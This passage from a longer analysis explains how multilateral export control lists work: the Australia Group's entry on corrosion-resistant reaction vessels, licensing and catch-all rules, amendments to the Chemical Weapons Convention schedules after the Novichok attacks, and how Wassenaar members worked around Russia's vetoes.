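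The entry applies only when all the contact surfaces qualify, presumably because a partly protected vessel would corrode wherever it was bare. Note 3 disregards gaskets, seals, screws and washers if they are interchangeable, so fitting a rubber washer does not remove a vessel from the list. The February 2020 text referred to chemicals "being processed or contained". The 2026 text omits those words, and Note 4 defines contact to include producing, processing, consuming, containing, storing and transferring a chemical, which leaves less room to dispute what a vessel does.

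The rest of the entry covers parts. It lists stirrers, with their blades and shafts, separately because a vessel may be shipped without one. It also lists tantalum repair kits. A tantalum plug or patch resists corrosion about as well as glass, so it can keep a vessel with a damaged glass lining in service. Controlling the kits therefore also affects vessels that a buyer already owns.

Two general notes prevent exporters from avoiding the list by selling a listed vessel as part of something larger. Under Note 1, governments should control an unlisted machine if a listed component is its principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove that component or use it for something else. Officials weigh the component's quantity, value and the know-how in it. A small unit built around one tantalum reactor might count, while a paper mill with a single listed valve probably would not. Note 2 covers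 a complete plant designed to make a weapons agent or a listed precursor "on any scale", so such a plant is covered even if its vessels hold less than 100 litres.

A statement further down the list exempts equipment specially designed for civil uses such as food processing or water purification, but only if the design also makes it unsuitable for handling weapons agents or listed precursors. Marketing a vessel as food equipment does not by itself exempt it.

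A chemical engineer with the drawings could probably classify most vessels quickly, but would still have to judge what counts as a principal element or an unsuitable design. A customs officer has a harder job because the volume and inner metal are seldom obvious from outside the crate. A white or blue glass lining may be visible through an open port, but otherwise the best clue is the manufacturer's nameplate. On the whole, the entry defines the controlled vessels well, largely because reaction vessel designs change slowly.

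It does less well on control of supply. The US Government handbook names ten countries where manufacturers of reaction vessels are headquartered, and all except China belong to the Australia Group.

### From order to delivery

Suppose a German company receives an order for a 6,000-litre glass-lined vessel from a trading firm acting for a drug manufacturer in a country outside the Australia Group. The company first classifies the vessel. Its volume is between the two limits and glass is one of the listed materials, so it falls under 2B350 and needs a licence.

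How much scrutiny the vessel gets depends on where it is going. If the customer were in Japan, the United States or one of eight other close partners, the company could normally use a general authorisation called EU001. Any exporter that meets its conditions can use it without getting approval for each sale. A company with regular customers elsewhere can apply for a global authorisation, which may cover several items and destinations, but it must first have an internal compliance programme. Our company needs an individual licence, which covers one exporter and one end user. To apply, it sends the German licensing authority the vessel's specifications, the contract and the buyer's statement of what the vessel is for.

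The official who handles the application works from the Australia Group's guidelines, which members have agreed to apply to every transfer of a listed item. The guidelines set out eight factors and leave officials free to consider others. Some concern the parties to the deal, such as whether any of them has been involved in secret procurement, and whether the end user has diverted an earlier purchase or had one refused. Others concern the recipient country's chemical and biological activities, the treaties that apply and the quality of the country's export controls. The official also considers whether the end user can store and handle the vessel securely and whether it suits the stated use. A drug manufacturer has plausible reasons to want glass lining. Because a trading firm stands between seller and user, the official should also ask whether the firm can produce an authenticated certificate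 that names the final user, and whether its assurances are credible.

Before approving the sale, the exporting government must satisfy itself that the buyer does not plan to re-export the vessel, or that the buyer's government would control any re-export under the same guidelines. Otherwise, it must obtain an assurance that nobody will transfer the vessel to a third country without the exporting government's consent.

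Governments write these factors into their own rules. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports, changed its licensing policy to match the guidelines the Australia Group adopted in June 2002.

Germany alone judges whether the buyer intends the vessel for a weapons programme or for terrorism, and whether there is a significant risk of diversion. It must refuse the licence if it finds either. The diversion ground matters because officials will rarely have proof of what a buyer intends.

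If Germany refuses an export licence, it notifies the other members so that the buyer can't just turn to a French or Japanese supplier. Under the group's no-undercut rule, a member that receives an essentially identical application may approve it only after consulting Germany, unless the refusal has expired or Germany has withdrawn it. For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee.

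The rule requires consultation but not agreement. France could listen to Germany's reasons, disagree and approve the sale, but it would have Germany's information when it decided, and Germany would know about the approval. The rule works only if French officials recognise that they are dealing with the same consignee.

Wassenaar's rule on refused sales is weaker than the Australia Group's. Its members need not consult anyone before approving a sale that another member has refused. If they approve an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal, they report it afterwards.

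If Germany approves the sale, customs officers check the shipment against the licence. The approval also covers the minimum know-how that the same end user needs to install, operate, maintain and repair the vessel, so the company can send the manual without separate permission. After delivery, control depends mainly on the buyer's promises. The guidelines do not require anyone to visit the drug factory to check that the vessel is there.

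### Controls on unlisted items

A weapons programme can use a published control list to work out what it can buy without a licence. Catch-all controls are meant to deal with this problem by making the licence requirement depend on the user instead of the item.

Under the Australia Group's guidelines, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the government tells the exporter that the item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons activities. An exporter who already knows of such an intention must notify the government, which decides whether to require a licence. EU law lets national governments require a licence even when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) publishes how each government has used this power, so that exporters know which rule applies to them.

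The group adopted these catch-all provisions in its new guidelines in June 2002. Several members already had such rules, and the guidelines made them a common commitment. Terrorism may have been another reason for the change, because the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters in the United States had come only months before, and governments were worried about terrorists as well as states. Brockmann notes that the group had originally been concerned with state programmes. A terrorist group may need less material and cruder equipment than an army does, so more of what it wants may fall below the thresholds on a list.

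Catch-all controls, like the Convention's general purpose criterion, depend on an item's purpose. The criterion makes a weapon illegal whether or not the supplier knew about it, but a catch-all control takes effect only when the exporter or the government knows or suspects the item's purpose. A deceived exporter will sell the item as ordinary goods.

Members also coordinate less closely on these cases. The no-undercut rule does not apply to catch-all refusals, and the guidelines only encourage governments to share information about them. A stricter rule would be difficult to apply, partly because two governments may hold different intelligence about the same buyer, and other members have no reason to look for the sale when the item is unlisted.

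Governments license a good deal of trade in unlisted items. The European Commission reports that "other/non-listed items" made up €3.2 billion, or 9 per cent, of the value of individual authorisations in 2024. Brockmann writes that many states prefer catch-all controls and outreach to companies when a technology is still changing, because they don't want to fix a definition too early. Under partitioned governance, a company selling an unlisted item would still have to pay attention to its customer, so the area outside the line would not be completely free.

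### How outsiders adopt the lists

Most states belong to neither regime. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation names China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Brazil among those outside the Australia Group. To join the Group, a country must make, export or tranship listed items, be in good standing under the chemical and biological weapons treaties, and already have an effective system of licensing and enforcement. All existing members must also agree. Only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined since 2007.

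In 2014 the group created another route, unilateral adherence. A government notifies the chair that it will follow the guidelines and control everything on the common lists, including future additions. The members do not vote on the notice or verify that the government complies. Kazakhstan adhered in 2015 and remained the only adherent for ten years. The Australia Group (2026) reported in its chair's statement after that year's annual meeting that Albania and Montenegro had adhered in 2025.

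Brockmann gives several reasons why so few governments have become adherents to the Australia Group. Governments may see adherence as second-class membership, and it does not lead automatically to full membership. Some believe they already meet their international obligations by controlling the Convention's scheduled chemicals and a few pathogens. The group has also been vague about what adherents get in return. Kazakhstan has received briefings on list changes, invitations to meetings and offers of help, but the group's website does not list these benefits.

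Many more states use the lists than have formally adhered to them. Singapore and the Philippines, for example, have adopted them in their national systems. One reason is United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), which is meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It was the first international legal requirement for all states to have adequate export controls. The resolution encourages national control lists but does not supply one. A government without specialists in corrosion-resistant alloys can save years of work by copying entries that others have already negotiated. It still has to train people to apply them, and adopting a list does not show that it has.

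### How much trade the lists affect

European Union figures show roughly how small a share of trade is controlled. In 2024 member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade, equal to 3 per cent of the Union's goods exports to the rest of the world. They refused 487 transactions worth €0.2 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of those exports.

| Type of authorisation | What it covers | Number in 2024 | Value |
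|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One exporter and one end user | 18,549 | €24 billion |
| Global | One exporter; one or more items and destinations | At most 2,127 | €36.5 billion |
| EU general | Any exporter that meets the conditions | 89,388 | €9 billion |
| National general | Any exporter that meets a member state's conditions | 23,406 | About €1 billion |

These figures exclude cyber-surveillance items, which the Commission reports separately. They still include goods as varied as nuclear materials and encryption products, so the chemical and biological share must be much smaller. Materials processing, a category that includes both reaction vessels and machine tools, accounted for 27 per cent of individual authorisations by number. Toxic chemicals, precursors, pathogens and related equipment made up 8 per cent of global authorisations.

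The 3 per cent figure is only an approximate measure of trade because global authorisations, which make up nearly half the total, often contain estimated or open-ended values. Some member states also did not supply data for every type.

The refusal rate also depends on which exports it is measured against. Most exports need no licence, and general authorisations involve no decision on a particular sale. If nearly all the refusals concerned applications for individual licences, officials turned down about one in forty of those applications, which is still low but far more than 0.01 per cent. The figures also exclude sales that a company gave up because it expected a refusal, and orders that a customer took elsewhere because the licence was slow.

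Even with these gaps, the figures suggest that a list can be long without blocking much trade. An exporter may have to search 1,800 items to check whether its product is listed, but about 97 per cent of exports by value are outside the system. Most exports that need authorisation also receive it. China was the largest destination for individual authorisations, at €9.6 billion, although it belongs to neither regime.

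### The complaint about closed clubs

Many developing countries object that a small group of mostly rich states decides what everyone else may buy. For chemicals, their legal argument rests on Article XI of the Convention, which bars members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their treaty obligations and that impede peaceful trade or the spread of knowledge in chemistry. Australia Group members nonetheless require licences for exports to other treaty members.

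Thiodiglycol is an ink solvent and a mustard gas precursor. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require a licence to sell it between two member countries, but it is also on the Australia Group's list, so a German company needs permission to sell it to a customer in Brazil.

The group also lists many precursors that the Convention does not schedule. The political scientist Alexander Kelle once counted 24 on a list of 63 (38 per cent). By October 2025 there were 51 on a list of 91 (56 per cent). Of those 51, the list marks 25 as "Not Listed" and leaves the space for a schedule number blank for 26. Most of the increase came in February 2020, when the group added 22 precursors of the Novichok nerve agents. Some of the older unscheduled entries are common industrial chemicals, such as sodium cyanide, which mining companies use to extract gold.

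Australia Group members reply that a licence requirement is not the kind of restriction Article XI forbids. Article I prohibits them from helping anyone make chemical weapons, and they say they need licensing to meet this obligation. The general purpose criterion also covers unscheduled precursors, so the gap between the lists is a weaker argument against licensing than it first appears. The legal question therefore depends on whether case-by-case licensing is a proportionate way to carry out Article I, not on how many of the group's entries are unscheduled.

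Supporters of export controls also argue that the controls make trade easier. In the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, the Australia Group's secretariat maintains that the group's activities do not hinder legitimate trade and create the confidence it depends on. Evans similarly calls export controls a "trade enabler". Licensing lets governments allow trade in sensitive goods that they might otherwise refuse entirely. It also gives a company some political protection if a customer later misuses what it sold. Brockmann points to research suggesting that countries benefit economically from adopting comprehensive controls because suppliers trust them more. This benefit is hard to prove, since a country that can run such a system may be an attractive partner anyway.

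The European figures support the members' claim that outright refusals are rare. They give less support to the claim in the group's June 2002 statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that members apply licensing without discrimination. The guidelines let governments use faster procedures for destinations with excellent non-proliferation records. In 2024, about 99 per cent of the uses of EU general authorisations were under EU001, which covers ten destinations, all of them wealthy. A drug company in Canada can usually get a reaction vessel from the EU without an individual licensing decision, while a company in Brazil may have to wait for one. There may be good security reasons for this difference, but it burdens some buyers more than others.

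China has taken the broader complaint to the United Nations General Assembly, where it has introduced three resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology. They call for fewer restrictions on peaceful trade and criticise regimes that choose their own members. China has its own interest in this, because many export controls on advanced technology target it. Brockmann nevertheless expects the campaign to make developing states more suspicious of the regimes. He thinks the Australia Group should respond by bringing in more members and adherents and by explaining its decisions better. The group already publishes its lists, its guidelines and the factors it considers when changing an entry, but it keeps its deliberations confidential.

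The complaint is also about who writes the rules, which low refusal rates do not address. India, long a critic of the regimes, now has a vote in the Australia Group. Albania and Montenegro have no vote, although they have promised to control whatever the group adds to its lists.

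## How an item gets onto a list or off it

Only a government can formally propose a change to the lists, but the idea often comes from someone else. According to Evans, requests to add an item usually start inside government, often in a ministry of defence or an intelligence agency. Requests to remove one tend to start with companies that need a licence for a product their foreign competitors can sell freely. The most common proposals reword an existing entry, perhaps because a licensing officer has noticed exporters keep misreading it, or because factories can now quickly produce a component they used to make to order.

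Governments with large industries have regular channels for collecting proposed changes to the lists. The US Department of Commerce, for example, holds advisory meetings where companies, academics and non-governmental groups can suggest them. For an entry that seldom changes, the process may start with a phone call to the responsible office.

### Wassenaar's yearly cycle

A Wassenaar proposal has thirteen parts. The first few name the country and the item, and set the current text of the entry beside the proposed text. The title is often an everyday name that appears nowhere on the list itself. The country then explains the background, gives a technical justification and answers a question on each of four selection criteria:

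- Is the item a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities?
- Can buyers get it from countries outside the Arrangement?
- Can governments control its export in practice?
- Does another regime already control it?

The last parts cover any changes needed in other entries, a date for reviewing the new text, and other information. Another criterion is a clear and objective specification, which the proposed text itself must provide.

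Proposals to tighten controls are usually based on a military danger. The reason given in one 2007 proposal was that fibre lasers had become light and efficient enough for a soldier to carry a battery-powered weapon for dazzling people looking through magnifying sights. The usual reason for proposing looser controls is that an item no longer meets one of the criteria. For example, a government that wanted to free certain satellites from control could show that a country outside the Arrangement sold satellites that did the same job.

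A country that wants to change a Wassenaar Arrangement list uploads its proposal to a secure system in early March, and the secretariat compiles the history of earlier changes to that part of the list. In June the Expert Group, where members' technical specialists negotiate the lists, meets for two weeks. It sorts the proposals, hears counter-proposals, sets up working groups for the difficult ones and finishes by polling every member on each proposal. Informal talks continue over the summer, and the group meets again in the autumn. If it agrees on a text, the members ratify it at their annual plenary in December. If it doesn't, they drop the proposal or carry it over to the next year. Under an unwritten rule, a proposal can remain under discussion for up to three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw and reformulate it.

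Evans wrote in 2014 that there were roughly 60 proposals in an average year and that discussing them took up to six weeks. Most of the other regimes handled only a few proposals a year, or went many years between changes.

Evans thinks that deciding what goes on a control list is partly political, though officials often call it technical and treat licensing as the political part. Their description lets specialists negotiate away from public attention. Members would easily agree that a head-up display built into a fighter jet is military and that one on open sale for civil aircraft is not. But the list entry has to set a point between them where control begins, by size, material, strength or some other property, and the choice of property determines whose products need a licence. A government preparing a proposal therefore asks how it would affect industry in other member countries, why any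 similar proposal failed, and whether this is a good year to try, since a member may reject every change that year because of an unrelated dispute.

The experts also have to draft entries with future technology in mind, because fields such as computing may advance by a generation before an entry reaches national law.

### The Australia Group's factors and its silence procedure

The Australia Group considers fewer proposals, from none to just under a dozen a year, and has no standard form for them. The Australian government circulates each proposal, and members first discuss it at a meeting between the annual plenaries. Technical experts meet during the plenary, and company representatives sometimes attend as part of a national delegation. The group has set up special advisory bodies for unfamiliar fields, beginning with one on synthetic biology in 2008.

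The Australia Group publishes four factors that members weigh when they consider adding, changing or removing an item:

1. whether anyone has used, developed, produced, transferred, sought or acquired it for chemical or biological weapons;
2. whether it has significant potential for such use;
3. whether controlling it would hinder the spread, development, production or use of these weapons;
4. whether governments could reasonably implement and enforce the control, in economic and administrative terms.

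The Australia Group has mostly concentrated on chemicals that weapons programmes were known to have sought or used, which, according to Evans, has kept its chemical lists short. Members may also consider other factors. The group began with a core list of five precursors and a longer warning list that members could apply if they wished. In 1991 they agreed to control everything on the warning list as well.

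The second factor lets the group act before there is a record of misuse. In 2020 it added the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome because of the virus's genetic similarity to the SARS virus and its potential use as a weapon. In 2024 it agreed to control automated peptide synthesizers, machines that build chains of amino acids. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) explains that newer machines work faster and make longer chains, which raised the risk that someone would use them to produce listed toxins.

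Members adopt many changes without a final meeting, through a silence procedure. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) describes it, members provisionally accept a measure at a meeting, and it becomes final unless one of them objects by a set date. In February 2020 the deadline was about three weeks after the meeting, but the period can last three months. This gives delegates time to consult their ministries at home, and a government with no strong view need not reply. Any one member can still stop the change, but only by objecting openly.

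### Amending the Convention's schedules

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides two ways to change the treaty. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the members ask for it. A majority of all members must vote in favour, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. This could easily take many years.

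Article XV, paragraph 4 of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes to most of the annexes. All changes to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the schedules, must follow this procedure. Paragraph 5 sets the deadlines.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Director-General of the OPCW sends the proposal to all members | Promptly |
| The Director-General evaluates its consequences | 60 days after receiving it |
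| The Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection | 90 days after receiving it |
| Members acknowledge the recommendation | 10 days |
| The recommendation becomes final unless a member objects | 90 days after members receive it |
| If a member objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides | Its next session |
| An approved change takes effect | 180 days after the Director-General notifies members, unless the Council or the Conference sets another period |

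If each body took all the time it is allowed and no one objected, a new entry would take effect about a year after a government proposed it. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that no state has to ratify the change.

An objection has less force under the Chemical Weapons Convention than in the two export control regimes, because a single state can delay a new entry but can't defeat it alone. An objection ends the automatic approval and sends the proposal to the Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, which treats it as a matter of substance. The CWC Review Conference Report's *The Conference of States Parties & the Review Conference* (2018), a newsletter written for non-governmental groups, describes the voting rule. The Conference first tries to reach consensus. If it fails, the chair defers the vote for 24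 hours and keeps trying, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt the proposal.

### Novichok: 600 days from proposal to force

Members had never changed the Annex on Chemicals before the Salisbury attack. The dates below come mainly from the text of one of the two decisions, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and from Costanzi and Koblentz's *Updating the CWC* (2020).

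| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attackers poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury |
| 12 April 2018 | The OPCW reports that laboratory analysis has confirmed the identity of the chemical, which is on no schedule |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits its own proposal, in five parts |
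| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal by consensus |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council declines to recommend the Russian proposal |
| April 2019 | Russia objects to the joint proposal |
| September 2019 | Russia drops the fifth part of its own |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies all members |
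| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect |

The joint proposal took 600 days to come into force, more than two years after the attack. Most of the delay was built into the treaty. The Director-General's evaluation came on day 59 and the Council's recommendation on day 90, both close to their deadlines, and the final waiting period took another 180 days. Without Russia's objection, the entries could have taken effect around eight months earlier, in about mid-October 2019.

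The first two parts of Russia's proposal covered some of the same agents as the joint proposal, but more narrowly. The third named one more Novichok. The fourth covered two families of carbamates that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. These compounds are chemically unrelated to Novichoks but interfere with the same enzyme in the nervous system. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some published sources had described as Novichoks. Council members could not agree whether this group met the criteria for Schedule 1, and the OPCW's staff concluded that it did not.

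On 30 April 2019 Russia offered to merge the two proposals. The three sponsors refused and insisted that the Conference vote on each separately. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that once Russia had dropped the disputed part, other members accepted the rest, and Russia stopped opposing the joint proposal. Costanzi and Koblentz call the result a victory for diplomacy, which seems fair given the hostility between the two sides at the time. But the voting rule probably helped. In June 2018 members had voted 82 to 24, against Russian opposition, to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Russia had good reason to think it might lose another vote, and a consensus that included part of its own proposal was a better outcome for it.

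The waiting period also gave states time to dismantle facilities before they had to declare them. States have to declare existing facilities that work with a newly scheduled chemical, but not those they have already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish a chemical weapons research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks originated. If the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia would have nothing there to declare. Russia denies that it ever researched or produced the agents.

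### Families and single names

The joint proposal described two families of compounds rather than naming the Salisbury agent. Each family has a common core and several attached groups of atoms, which may vary in size up to ten carbon atoms. The first family has more than 6,000 members, even counting only those with the simplest, unbranched groups.

Members can adopt a family entry without knowing exactly what a secret programme produced. The entry also stops a weapons maker from avoiding control by making a trivial change to a listed molecule. If the Conference had listed only the Salisbury agent, each closely related chemical would have needed its own proposal and perhaps another 600 days.

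A family of chemicals is harder to look up than a single chemical. The November 2019 decision gave no registry numbers for its example chemicals. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), issued a month later, supplied numbers for a few examples in each family. For any other member of a family, someone with chemical training has to compare its structure with the text of the schedule.

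A new entry may cover a single compound rather than a whole family, as the entry for Russia's additional Novichok does. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this left a loophole for closely related compounds and urged members to extend the entry to the whole family. Four months later, Navalny was poisoned with an unlisted agent.

The broad listing disrupted little legitimate trade because hardly anyone outside a defence laboratory has a use for these agents. An equally broad listing of precursors with civilian uses would disrupt more.

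### The Australia Group follows

The Conference added agents to Schedule 1 but no new precursors, so the new entries did not cover the chemicals needed to make Novichoks. The Australia Group considered these precursors at a meeting in Bratislava on 5 and 6 February 2020. The silence procedure closed on 28 February, and the Australia Group (2020) announced the listing the same day, 93 days after the Conference's decision and 100 days before it took effect.

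The group's procedure was much quicker, taking only about three weeks from meeting to adoption, but the new controls still arrived almost two years after Salisbury because the group started late. According to Evans, it generally prefers to let the Convention's members act first and then adjust its own lists, unless the matter is urgent and those members cannot agree. The group's chair described the precursor listing as following and complementing the Conference's decision.

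In 2020 the Australia Group listed precursors individually, as it usually does, adding 24 by the Bureau of Industry and Security's count. Listing chemicals one by one makes it easier to leave something out. In 2023 members noticed that they had not controlled a chemical useful for making some of those precursors, and agreed to add it. The American rule implementing the decision took effect in December 2024, nearly five years after the original listing.

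### From the common list to national law

Some Wassenaar members need no time to put a list change into national law because they use the Arrangement's lists directly. Others take almost a year because they have to translate the text or fit it into a differently organised national list.

The United States, a large exporter, took about nine to 19 months to implement the Australia Group decisions covered by three Bureau of Industry and Security rules. All three were published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. *Implementation of the Understandings Reached at the June 2013 Australia Group* (2014) appeared in March 2014 and also carried out decisions from December 2012. *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions* (2015) appeared in June 2015, and *Implementation of the February 2015 Australia Group (AG) Intersessional Decisions*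 (2016) in June 2016.

| Australia Group meeting | US rule took effect | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 26 March 2014 | 15 months |
| June 2013 | 26 March 2014 | 9 months |
| November 2013 | 16 June 2015 | 19 months |
| February 2015 | 7 June 2016 | 16 months |
| February 2020 | 17 June 2020 | 4 months |

The longest delay probably did little harm, because the main decision of November 2013 merged two lists of pathogens without changing what they covered, although the same meeting also revised the controls on certain valves. The United States adopted the controls on Novichok precursors in four months, so it can evidently move faster when it considers a change urgent.

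Members apply different rules until the last of them has adopted a list change. In 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule without first asking for public comments because, it warned, any delay would disrupt trade and create tension between members. The silence procedure on the oldest decisions in that rule had closed a year earlier.

The Convention avoids some of this unevenness by setting one date for changes to take effect in all member states. According to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, Australia's revised chemical weapons and import regulations both came into force on that date, 7 June 2020, and its export list already covered the new chemicals.

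### Taking items off

Removing an item from a regime's list requires consensus and someone to push for the change. The push usually comes from a company that is losing sales, though governments sometimes initiate it when they find that an item has become widely available.

Members may keep controlling an item after it is removed from the common list. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) recorded Wassenaar's removal of certain software and technology for aviation control systems, it placed a national control on them in the same rule, so American exporters could still need a licence for them.

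Narrowing an entry can be easier than deleting it. The Australia Group's list used to refer to "botulinum toxins", which left it unclear whether the entry covered types that do not attack the nervous system. In 2023 members limited the entry to botulinum neurotoxins, the types they considered more likely to be used as weapons. This made it clear to exporters that the entry did not cover the other types, and no government had to argue for removing botulinum from the list.

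The Convention's procedure also covers removals, but members took nothing off the schedules between 1997 and the end of 2019. Few companies use Schedule 1 chemicals, so there is little commercial demand to remove them. Companies that use Schedule 3 chemicals have more reason to want a removal, but their main duty is to report production within a broad range, so campaigning to change the treaty would hardly be worth the effort.

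### What gets a proposal through

Evidence of past use, or at least of a past weapons programme, greatly helps the case for listing a chemical. Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the Convention because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of nerve agent. In 2009 a former Soviet chemist published the structures in a book, and the schedules still did not change. The listing procedure started only after an attack, which produced laboratory results that the OPCW could cite in its decision. The carbamates had never become weapons, but the American research programme gave Russia a documented reason to list them. Partitioned governance would often require action earlier, when a government's only evidence may be intelligence that it is unwilling to share.

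It also helps if a licensing officer can measure what the entry describes, and a danger that nobody has yet learned to measure is much harder to put into such an entry. The Australia Group's control on toxic gas monitors, for example, applies to instruments that detect weapons agents or listed precursors below 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre. In 2023 members found that they were not all judging instruments the same way. Every monitor's signal fluctuates slightly even in clean air, and the entry did not define how far a reading had to rise above that noise to count as detection. Members agreed that, for most instruments, the signal must exceed three times the standard deviation of the readings from a blank sample. Officials in different countries can now test the same monitor and expect the same answer.

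Industry's consent also matters, and it was easy to get for the Novichok proposals. The OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful use for the agents. The US government asked companies in August 2019 whether the new entries would affect their business, and Australia's authority consulted its industry and found no past or present interest in making, processing or consuming the chemicals. Even for the 24 precursors, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected at most 25 extra licence applications a year. A dangerous item with a large civilian market would meet more resistance. The Australia Group's fourth factor allows members to cite the cost to their companies, and under the consensus rule one government's objection is enough to block a listing.

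## What happens when one member blocks a change

Russia has blocked several additions to the Wassenaar lists since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The consensus rule gives it a veto, even though many other members now use export controls against it.

A new Wassenaar entry normally passes into the EU's dual-use list, and EU sanctions ban the sale of anything on that list to Russia, with some exceptions. By agreeing to a new entry, Russia would usually be agreeing to an EU ban on selling it the item. Voting to remove an entry would help Russia less, because a separate annex to the sanctions may still ban the item, as *EU export control list update* (National Law Review, 2026) explains.

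Russia nonetheless has reasons to stay. According to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, summarised in WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), Russia values membership for its international status and because it can make sure the Arrangement is not directed against it and veto proposals that could harm its interests.

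### What failed and what passed

The short statements published by the chairs of Wassenaar's annual plenaries don't mention vetoes, so outsiders learn about blocked proposals from member governments and analysts. According to a 2026 backgrounder by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and several governments later adopted such controls on their own. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) cites a European Parliament briefing that likewise describes the EU as adding technologies to its control list that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar. The additions included quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, and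 advanced computing circuits.

Other proposals still passed. In December 2022 members adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and on a type of motor for submarines, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). A year later they agreed to control some equipment for producing electronic components (*Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes*, 2023), so some controls on chip-making and related equipment could still pass.

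The December 2024 plenary added sub-orbital spacecraft to the munitions list. It also added technology for producing the metal alloy powders used in high-performance 3D printing to the dual-use list, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024).

In December 2025 the members updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites. They removed entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) is the only one of the four statements that reports no new controls. Because it is a summary, it may omit a minor addition, but it would probably include a major one. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December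 2026. As of 4 December, no outcome appeared to be public.

Some of the 2025 changes mattered to companies. When the EU put the latest regime decisions into its own list, it raised the licensing threshold for one common class of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts. Russia evidently let members relax controls and tidy up entries but blocked the additions they most wanted.

### Working around the veto

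The members that wanted the blocked controls first wrote them into national law, building on their earlier discussions of the items in Wassenaar. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (Helder, 2025) lists the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the UK among the countries that introduced their own controls. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* adds Germany, Finland and Sweden.

The United States, which had the largest market among them, followed in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed licence requirements on quantum computers and their components, advanced chip-making equipment and some machines for 3D printing metal. It also created a licence exception for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This gave other governments a reason to copy the American entries closely, because doing so could spare their companies some American paperwork.

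EU states can also apply one another's lists. A government that adopts a national list notifies the European Commission, which publishes it. Other EU governments may then require a licence for the listed items, even if their own lists omit them. For example, if a company tried to avoid a Dutch control by shipping a chip-making machine from Belgium, Belgian officials could require a licence based on the Dutch list. This closes the gap only where officials choose to use the power. The compilation described in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) covers only Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, and their lists differ widely. The Dutch list covers chip-making equipment, while Spain's also includes quantum computers, surveillance systems and ammonium nitrate.

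An EU-wide control was harder to arrange. According to the Commission, the EU has no authority to adopt uniform controls outside the regimes, except on cyber-surveillance, because the member states hold the seats in bodies such as Wassenaar. Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets the Commission amend the list to match commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes. Lawyers could read this as covering only what a regime has agreed. In January 2024 the Commission proposed a wider reading, in which member states could accept a commitment as Wassenaar members even if Wassenaar as a whole had not adopted it.

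On 23 May 2025 the EU member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Cyprus is not a member of the Arrangement. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission acknowledged that Wassenaar had not yet added some of the items covered by these commitments to its list. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced the whole EU list the day after the regulation was published, and the EU used the same procedure again in 2026.

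| Step | 2025 update | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Member states report further commitments | 23 May 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| The Commission adopts the new list | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| The Official Journal publishes it | 14 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| It takes effect | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |

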